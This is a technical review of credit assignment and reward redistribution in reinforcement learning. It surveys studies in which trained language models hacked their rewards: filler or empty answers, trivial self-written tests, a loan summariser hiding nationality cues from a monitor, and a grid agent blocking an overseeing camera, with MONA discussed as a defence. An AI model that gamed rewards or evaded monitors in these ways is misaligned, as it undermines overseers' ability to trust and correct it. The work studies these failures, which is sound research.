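An agent exploits a learned reward when it raises that reward without raising the original return. This can happen because the model overestimates the return an action will lead to, or because it gives a bonus that the agent can collect many times. If the learned rewards in every episode add up to the true return, an agent that maximises their total cannot exploit them in either way.

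### A decoy in the key task

In the three-step key task, taking the key leads to a reward of 10 at the door. Suppose the agent can instead take a decoy box that turns out to contain a reward of 4. The model has seen few episodes with the box and predicts a return of 9 once the agent takes it. As in the earlier example, it underestimates the key and predicts 8.

| Choice at step 2 | Credit for waiting | Credit for the choice | Total without correction | Leftover correction | Total with correction |
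|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key | 5 | +3 | 8 | +2 | 10 |
| Decoy | 5 | +4 | 9 | −5 | 4 |

Without the correction, an agent that maximises the new rewards learns to take the decoy. Its total under those rewards rises from 8 to 9, while its true return falls from 10 to 4. With the correction, taking the key earns a total of 10, compared with 4 for the decoy.

As before, this works only if the learner counts the correction and does not discount it too heavily.

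More options make a decoy more likely. Suppose the room also contains 100 worthless objects, and the model's predictions for them have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5. The highest of the 100 predictions will average about 12.5, which is more than the key is worth, even though the errors average zero.

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that comes close to testing RUDDER's credits without the correction. They used Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, a model that reads a partial solution to a math problem and estimates the chance of success. Each answer's only reward was the model's last estimate. If a prediction starts at zero, its changes add up to its last value, so each answer got the same total reward as it would from uncorrected RUDDER credits.

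A language model with 1.5 billion parameters was trained on problems from the 2024 AIME. Its average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but its accuracy never exceeded about 4 percent. A leftover correction would have subtracted 0.8 at the end of a wrong answer with a prediction of 0.8, making its total reward zero.

Tiwari and colleagues then reworded the trained model's answers to new problems without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and the rewording lowered it to 0.472, so they attribute 43 percent of the gain to style. The other 57 percent is not good evidence of better reasoning, because accuracy on the training problems barely changed. Those problems were very hard for such a small model, so it had few correct answers to learn from.

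### Collecting the same bonus again

Suppose the model assigns a reward of 3 each time the agent picks up the key, and the agent can put the key down again. The agent can then earn 12 by picking it up four times, which is more than the reward for opening the door.

Differences between predictions prevent this. If the model predicts 8 when the agent has the key and 5 when it does not, picking it up earns 3 and putting it down costs 3. Between any two steps m and n, the credits add up to

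(gₘ₊₁ − gₘ) + … + (gₙ − gₙ₋₁) = gₙ − gₘ

The net credit from a loop is zero if the prediction is the same at both ends. A prefix prediction depends on the whole history, so a faulty model could raise it slightly on every lap. But the credits for an episode always add up to the last prediction, so if no prediction exceeds 10, the agent cannot collect more than 10 in credit, however many laps it makes. The leftover correction then removes any credit beyond the actual return.

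Temporal Value Transport and synthetic returns never subtract the credit they add, so they have no such limit. Synthetic returns would give the bonus of 3 in this example if the key's learned contribution were 10 and its weight 0.3. If the agent picked up the key four times and then opened the door, the regression would predict too large a reward at the door and lower the key's contribution. But an agent that spent the whole episode picking up the key and putting it down would produce little data to correct the bonus.

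Language models have collected bonuses in this way. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) added scores from a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, to the reward for a correct answer. The language model learned to write many short filler steps, some only a single word or an emoji. A filler step could score as little as 0.12, but every positive score added to the total, and one answer reached a return of 146.42.

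Accuracy on the MATH problems was 24.90 percent before training. One pass through the data with step scores lowered it to 11.16 percent, whereas training on correct answers alone raised it to 30.58 percent.

Gao and colleagues then rewarded each step with the difference between its score and the next step's. When these rewards are summed, every score except the first cancels, so adding filler no longer raises the total. Accuracy rose to 30.68 percent, which suggests that cancellation removed the harm but that the step scores added almost nothing. Adding a cap that keeps high-scoring steps from earning a positive reward raised accuracy to 31.44 percent.

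Their repair limits the total reward but does not conserve it, because the first step's score remains in the sum. A correct answer earned 5, and a step score is at most 1. Suppose one opening to a solution scores 0.98 and succeeds 60 percent of the time, while another scores 0.20 and succeeds 70 percent of the time. The average totals are 3.98 and 3.70, so training would favour the opening that succeeds less often.

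Averaging the scores has not solved the problem in later work. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes models that split simple operations into many correct sub-steps, which reduced the effect of one error on the average. When the rule instead divided each step's reward by the number of steps, models put the whole solution into a single step. Repetition also returned in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), where a model learning to write critiques began to repeat identical ones, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell.

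### Which methods conserve the total?

The methods covered so far differ widely in how closely an episode's learned total matches its original return:

| Match with the original total | Methods |
|---|---|
| Exact | RUDDER with the leftover correction, Explanatory World Models, PaCPO, attention-based credit |
| Exact under a condition | SECRET (if the potential ends at zero), TAR² (for the team, not for each agent), RED (apart from a constant for each prompt) |
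| Approximate | RUDDER without the correction, least-squares regression, randomized return decomposition, Generative Return Decomposition, LaRe, SPA-RL |
| None guaranteed | IRCR, Temporal Value Transport, synthetic returns, PRIME, PAMT |

An approximate match can be very close on recorded episodes and still be far off for an action the agent has rarely tried, as with the decoy.

Hindsight credit assignment, COCOA and counterfactual credit assignment do not belong in the table because they do not give the agent a separate learned total to maximise.

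Even when a reward is split exactly, an agent can still exploit flaws in the original reward. RED and attention-based credit divide the score of a reward model, which is a proxy for human preferences. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to apologies. The language model kept apologising until training collapsed. Dividing those scores exactly among the tokens would not have removed the incentive to apologise.

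### Can refitting keep up?

Ren and colleagues expect repeated refitting on new episodes to bring the learned reward closer to the true objective, so the model's errors may not last. This is a reasonable expectation for return decomposition, because every new episode comes with its true return, but a process reward model usually needs new labels for individual steps.

Refitting corrects the decoy more slowly when more old data supports the error. If the prediction of 9 is an average with the weight of 20 earlier episodes, six visits to the box bring it below the key's 8. If it has the weight of 1,000 episodes, it takes 251 visits. Until the prediction falls, the agent trains on a reward that favours the decoy, and by then it may have almost stopped trying the key. It would then need to explore again to find the key.

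*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that a good fit to the data collected so far does not guarantee good behaviour under the new policy, because that policy produces different data. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) gives an example in which a process reward model was trained on 10,000 attempts at a task, and the agent's process reward kept rising after its success rate had peaked and begun to fall. The paper suggests that the policy may have moved too far from the training data, or that there may have been too few attempts.

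Late correction may also leave an agent prone to exploiting the reward again. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) studied a language model trained on a reward with three known kinds of exploit. When the experimenters blocked two of them, the model concentrated on the third. In another branch, 80 training steps with a correct reward almost eliminated the exploitation. When the experimenters restored the flawed reward, sustained exploitation returned within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. Refitting could therefore suppress exploitation but leave the model able to resume it quickly if a later version of the reward had a similar flaw.

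Refitting the model works best when it is done often, the agent keeps exploring, and new episodes count more than old ones. The leftover correction can be applied before the model improves.

### PURE and rewards for good steps

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-documented case of exploitation. Its method, PURE, trains a process reward model on PRM800K, a collection of human judgements about whether individual steps in math solutions are correct. A language model then earned rewards for steps that the reward model scored highly. These rewards were not shares of an outcome reward, so when the language model received no others, nothing made an answer's total reward depend on whether the answer was right.

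They observed three kinds of exploitation:

- **Planning without solving.** The model described how it would approach a problem but never did the calculation. Planning steps scored higher than steps of the solution, where errors could occur.
- **A single long step.** The process reward model treated a blank line as the end of a step, and the language model stopped using blank lines. The cause was a baseline that the training system subtracted once per step. With a baseline of 0.1, an answer with a total score of 0.6 keeps 0.5 if it has one step and nothing if it has six.
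- **No solution at all.** The model wrote "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or left the answer empty. The process reward model reads from left to right, so it scored these openings highly without knowing that nothing would follow.

Cheng and colleagues blame the usual practice of adding up rewards, since the total can grow with the number of steps. Their alternative counts only the worst step. If step w has the lowest score in an answer with n steps, the return from step t is

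Gₜ = min(rₜ, …, rₙ) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w

In practice, they multiply each score by a weight proportional to exp(−rₜ/0.1), which gives nearly all the weight to the lowest score. Some invented scores show what changes:

| Answer | Step scores | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan and wrong calculation | 0.9, 0.8, −0.5 | 1.2 | −0.5 |
| Plan and right calculation | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 2.4 | 0.7 |
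| Plan only | 0.9, 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Long plan only | 0.9, then 0.8 eleven times | 9.7 | 0.8 |

Summing the scores earns the long plan about four times as much as the correct solution. Taking the minimum instead removes the reward for extra planning, but the short plan still beats the correct solution, because stopping early can never lower the minimum of the scores already given. The agent is therefore still rewarded for leaving out any step that might score badly.

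The experiments fit this analysis. Training with summed scores collapsed at step 25, even when a tenth of the problems also had a reward for the correct answer. By step 80, average accuracy on five math tests was around 30 percent, down from 39.5 percent before training. Training with the minimum score stayed stable for more than 200 steps and peaked at 49.3 percent, compared with 48.3 percent for a model rewarded only for correct answers. At step 270, however, the process reward rose while correct answers dropped sharply. Cheng and colleagues saw such exploitation in every run that relied on step scores alone, and consider it inevitable with this kind of process reward model.

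Tiwari and colleagues found the same weakness in another process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, when they used its lowest step score as the reward. Within 100 training steps, the language model was answering every problem with one sentence saying that it would solve the problem step by step. It received the maximum reward of 1.0 for these answers, although none of them was correct.

PURE achieved its best result, an average of 53.3 percent across five tests, by combining the minimum with correct-answer rewards for a tenth of the problems. Most of its five-point lead over correct-answer rewards alone came from one test, AMC23, where it scored 82.5 percent against 60. On the other four tests, it led by an average of only 0.6 points.

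This combination also failed in a run with doubled process rewards. Training collapsed at step 365, shortly after the answer checker began to accept long, highly repetitive answers as correct. Cheng and colleagues tried giving such answers a reward of zero, but the model learned to repeat itself in different words, which their repetition measure did not detect. A conserved split would not have prevented this, because the outcome reward itself was faulty.

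Later work on process reward models supports the general finding. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) warns that these models can be severely exploited during reinforcement learning and that rewards for the whole answer sometimes work better. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) trained one without human labels. Exploitation still occurred, but less often and less severely than with a model trained on labels.

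None of this shows that an agent can exploit a redistribution whose rewards add up exactly to the original return. If a correction makes up any difference between the model's total and the actual return, an empty answer that the checker rejects would receive a total reward of zero, however highly the model scored it.

### Missing direct tests

To test return decomposition directly, one would train the same agent with and without the leftover correction and check whether its learned total and true return diverge. The experiments on RUDDER, IRCR and randomized return decomposition described earlier compared learning speed and true returns. Their good results suggest that exploitation did not ruin those runs, but the robot tasks are an easy test because their returns are additive.

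Direct tests of implicit process rewards, such as those PRIME uses, are also hard to find. PRIME keeps the outcome reward, which should discourage exploitation, but the language model in Gao and colleagues' experiments also had a reward for correct answers and still learned to write filler.

Any such test would have to examine what the agent does, because the learned reward can also rise while the outcome stays flat when the agent is still learning the task. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) gave partial credit for reaching intermediate results in a single AIME problem. One model, which they had first trained to avoid the correct solution, reached an average reward of about 0.6 without any correct answers. They interpret this as relearning parts of the solution. Training the unmodified model with the same partial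 credit raised its success rate on the problem from 3.9 to 92.2 percent, compared with 10.2 percent when only the final answer counted.

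## Do these methods avoid the specification risks of hand-designed shaping?

Learned credit assignment removes one risk of hand-designed bonuses, because nobody has to guess which steps deserve a reward. It does not correct mistakes in the outcome reward, and it may help the agent find them sooner.

### No one has to guess which steps matter

Randløv and Alstrøm's simulated cyclist rode in circles because its designers rewarded it for riding towards the goal. RUDDER doesn't need designers to choose such bonuses, because its network learns from returns. A lap that ends where it began barely changes the chance of reaching the goal, so the credits along the lap should roughly cancel. If the network gets this wrong, a correction for the remaining error still keeps the best policy the same.

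Learned credit can also favor a solution the designer did not foresee. Suppose the agent has time to try only one of two routes to a treasure worth 10. The door works 80 percent of the time with the key, and the window always works, so the average returns are 8 for the door and 10 for the window. A designer who never noticed the window adds a bonus of 3 for taking the key, which raises the door's average to 11 and makes it look better than the window. An exact redistribution keeps the averages at 8 and 10.

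This is a strong argument against ad hoc bonuses, but a weaker one against potential-based shaping, which already leaves the best policy unchanged. A bad potential slows training, and so does bad credit from a network. Learned credit still has the advantage that nobody has to write the potential. That matters most for tasks such as mathematical proof, where few designers could say in advance how much progress a half-finished argument represents.

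### A flawed outcome reward keeps its flaw

The invariance theorem guarantees that the objective stays as the designer wrote it, which may not be what they meant. Suppose a coding agent writes tests for a sorting function and then writes the function. The outcome reward is 1 if the function passes the agent's tests and 0 otherwise. The agent can write broad tests, or it can tamper with its evaluation by testing only a list that is already sorted.

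The current policy uses broad tests half the time and trivial tests the other half. Its functions pass 40 percent of the time with broad tests and 90 percent with trivial ones, so an exact model predicts 0.65 at the start.

| Episode | Starting prediction | Credit for the tests | Credit for the code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial tests, code passes | 0.65 | +0.25 | +0.10 | 1 |
| Trivial tests, code fails | 0.65 | +0.25 | −0.90 | 0 |
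| Broad tests, code passes | 0.65 | −0.25 | +0.60 | 1 |
| Broad tests, code fails | 0.65 | −0.25 | −0.40 | 0 |

Every total is correct, and so is the credit, because the trivial tests did raise the chance of a reward. A hindsight method also credits the trivial tests. They appear in 69 percent of successful episodes but only half of all episodes, so their hindsight ratio is about 1.4. If functions written for trivial tests rarely sort other inputs correctly, both methods train the agent to write worse code.

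The agent could eventually learn the same trick from the original reward, but better credit assignment lets it learn the trick sooner. Suppose the sorting function is one job among many, and the other jobs add unrelated rewards with a standard deviation of 5. An agent that averages whole returns needs about 5,000 episodes of each kind to measure the 0.5 gap between trivial and broad tests with a standard error of 0.1. An exact redistribution gives the test-writing step +0.25 or −0.25 every time. Removing the noise makes loopholes easier to learn, just as it does good actions.

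A designer could correct the objective by adding an ordinary bonus for varied tests, because such a bonus can change the best policy. Potential-based shaping and exact redistribution leave the best policy unchanged, so a designer who uses them has to fix the outcome reward itself.

### Choices that people still make

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey, break the definition of a training problem into the reward, the states, the actions, the end of an episode and the discount. For language models, the states and actions follow from the way the model writes text, and designers commonly set the discount factor to 1, which suits the theorem behind redistribution. The reward needs much more care. Most credit methods then add choices of their own:

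| Choice | Methods that need it |
|---|---|
| Features of the state or outcome | Return regressions (the state must make the return additive), COCOA (what counts as an outcome), SECRET (what the network can see), the health-trial system (a causal diagram) |
| Segments or cutting points | RREDCoT, SCAR, VinePPO |
| Reference answers or solutions | RREDCoT in its main run, PAMT |
| A baseline or reference policy | PRIME and ITPO (a reference model), C3 (a default turn), SECRET (a source of successful episodes) |
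| A language model's prior knowledge | LaRe, Explanatory World Models, HCAPO, C3 |
| Weights and thresholds | Temporal Value Transport, synthetic returns, PaCPO, randomized return decomposition |

RUDDER needs few of these, but its designers still decide what the network sees and whether to add the leftover correction.

Some ways of splitting a model's reasoning into segments bring back the guesswork that learned credit was meant to remove. Ielanskyi and colleagues point out that splitting at words such as "Wait" assumes the model thinks like a person. Splitting where the model was uncertain may mark places where it was only choosing between synonyms. Their hybrid method reduces both problems but still requires someone to set the number of segments.

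A reference solution can favour the method its supplier knows, much like the bonus for the key. Ielanskyi and colleagues allow several reference solutions, including ones written by a teacher model or taken from the trained model's own successful attempts. They consider it safe to assume that correct solutions rarely differ much from the reference, at least in mathematics. That assumption looks less safe for open-ended work such as software design.

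Process reward models shift the guesswork from the reward designer to whoever labels the steps. Developers can generate labels automatically by sampling continuations, but Yang and colleagues report that researchers have found these labels are often worse than human ones.

A poor choice in any of these categories mainly slows learning when the totals are exact, but it can change what the agent learns to do when they aren't.

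### Approximate models lose the guarantee

Many of these methods fit a model and never correct the reward totals it predicts, so a worse policy that the model overrates can become the new best policy. Published training runs have also dropped conditions that the theory requires. Explanatory World Models discounted the redistributed rewards, and RREDCoT used shares that did not always add up to 1. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that those agents learned the right goal, though this does not show that they learned the wrong one.

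A learned reward is also harder to inspect. Anyone who read the cyclist's reward could have spotted the loophole, but nobody can read a network's weights that way. A designer can still list the steps that received the most credit. In the sorting example, the trivial tests would stand out on that list, so learned credit could help a designer find a loophole.

### MONA blocks credit between steps

The trivial tests earn nothing until the agent writes code that passes them. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this multi-step reward hacking, an undesired plan whose high return depends on at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. Its remedy stops later rewards from influencing earlier actions, which is the opposite of improving credit assignment.

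The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The agent learns to choose each action for the sum

r_MONA(s, a) = r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

Here r_I is the immediate reward, and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. Farquhar and colleagues describe r_A as a kind of reward shaping, so MONA, by design, goes back to using human judgement to decide which steps deserve a reward.

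In the sorting example, suppose the overseer gives broad tests 0.09 and trivial ones 0.08. An ordinary agent adds the expected reward for the code, which brings the totals to 0.49 for broad tests and 0.98 for trivial ones, so it writes trivial tests. A MONA agent compares only the overseer's rewards and writes broad tests.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that an ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward, whereas a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current ones. The current rewards include the overseer's approval, so a MONA agent may still learn to mislead the overseer.

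MONA was tested in three settings. In the first, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a Python problem and then the code. Another copy of the model rated the tests for validity and correctness. MONA and ordinary training used the same rewards, with ten runs each, and differed only in whether the reward for the code also trained the test-writing step. On a sorting problem, after about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent wrote the same test ten times, with an already sorted list, and code that returned its input unchanged. The ordinary agent earned more measured reward than the MONA agent but did worse on held-out tests.

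In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. The data were biased so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. The reward was +1 for matching that decision and −1 otherwise, so an agent that didn't use nationality could average at most 0.4. Over five runs, the ordinary agent scored above 0.4, while the penalty for mentioning nationality stayed below 0.002. It had learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary, and its score fell sharply when the experimenters swapped the nationality on otherwise identical applications. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the swap had no effect on its score.

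The third setting was a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and a penalty of 0.01 for each move. The episode ends when the camera detects a box going in, but an agent that blocks the camera's view can push in both. Episodes last at most 50 moves, for a total penalty of at most 0.5, so blocking the camera increases total reward whenever the agent has time to push in the second box. Agents that planned only a few moves ahead pushed in one box, as intended, while those that planned further ahead learned to block the camera. In another test, MONA training stopped an agent from blocking the camera even though it had always done so at the start, so MONA's benefit does not come only from preventing agents from discovering the trick.

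In the loan task, the hacking returned when Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's approval with the result of letting a frozen model make the decision from the summary. They therefore want approval to depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on what happened when the agent tried it. VinePPO estimates credit in a similar way to the frozen-model test, by letting a model finish a partial answer. RUDDER also learns its predictions from outcomes, so an agent trained only on RUDDER's immediate credits would look short-sighted but would still receive +0.25 for trivial tests.

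These results support the argument that long-range credit can strengthen multi-step hacking. However, the experiments compared ordinary training with blocked credit and did not test RUDDER or any other redistribution method, so it is still unknown how much redistribution would speed up such hacking.

### The cost of MONA and its critics

An agent trained with MONA gives up good plans that the overseer does not understand, along with the bad ones. The paper's example is "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016 and experts at first took for a mistake. If the approval equals the value of the next state under an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert, but an agent trained in the ordinary way will usually earn more measured reward. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and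 recommended better monitoring first.

The experiments provide little evidence about this drawback because each used a deliberately flawed measured reward. In the grid task, the approval also came from a value function calculated with the correct reward, which a designer would not normally have.

MONA does not stop hacks that take a single step, such as code that looks up the expected output for each test. It also does not guarantee that the agent avoids longer hacks. Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. A short-sighted agent can therefore reach a high long-term return by accident, and it can reach a multi-step hack in the same way.

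In a podcast interview, Filan (2025) asked David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, why the method had worked in the coding task. Trivial tests are correct, so a rater that scored only correctness would not score thorough tests any higher. Lindner replied that the rater probably also gave higher scores to more thorough tests, and that the team had not tried rewarding correctness alone. The result may therefore depend on a preference that nobody specified, although the ordinary agent had the same rater and still learned to hack.

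Filan also raised an objection from a 2020 essay by the researcher Richard Ngo. An overseer might approve a business plan because they correctly foresee that it will make money, but fail to foresee that it will do so dishonestly. The danger lies in partial foresight, because an overseer who foresaw neither the profit nor the dishonesty would have no reason to favour the plan, and one who foresaw both would reject it. Lindner agreed that this could happen if a prediction market supplied the approval, but thought it unlikely when a person thinks the plan through.

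Lindner acknowledged that the test environments were unrealistic. He said in June 2025 that the work was more than a year old and that more realistic experiments had since become much easier.

Heath (2026) followed up the grid task in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. In the data Farquhar and colleagues released, ordinary PPO blocked the camera and hacked the reward in 91.5 percent of cases, and MONA did so in none. Heath took these figures from the original runs, so they are not an independent replication.

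Heath's new experiments replaced the perfect approval with trained classifiers that predicted whether an action would lead to intended behaviour or hacking. The best run had no hacking but behaved as intended only 11.9 percent of the time, compared with 99.9 percent under perfect approval. It trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original runs, and most settings were run only once. As Heath notes, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, so this is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

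### Five approaches compared

| Approach | What a human specifies | What it guarantees | How it fails | How to detect the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made bonuses | Which steps earn a bonus, and how much | Nothing about the best policy | The agent collects bonuses and neglects the task | Bonuses rise while the original return stalls |
| Potential-based shaping | A potential for each state | The same best policy as the original reward | A poor potential slows learning | Compare learning speed with an unshaped agent |
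| Exact redistribution | The outcome reward and the model's inputs | The same best policy, if the learner counts all later reward and does not discount | Wrong credit slows learning, and right credit can speed up a hack | Check every episode's total, and inspect the steps with the most credit |
| Approximate proxy rewards | Features, segments, reference solutions or a language-model prior | At most a bound on the error, under assumptions about the data | The agent seeks out steps that the model overrates | Compare the learned total with the true return on new episodes |
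| Hindsight gradients | What counts as an outcome, or how well a summary must hide the action | The right gradient on average, if the hindsight model meets its conditions | Outdated probabilities or leaked actions push the policy the wrong way | Test the hindsight model on new episodes, and compare its updates with an ordinary policy gradient |

All five approaches also inherit any flaw in the original reward, and comparing returns will not reveal it. In the loan task, the agent's return was high and the monitor found almost nothing. The experimenters exposed the problem by changing the nationality, which changed the agent's decisions.
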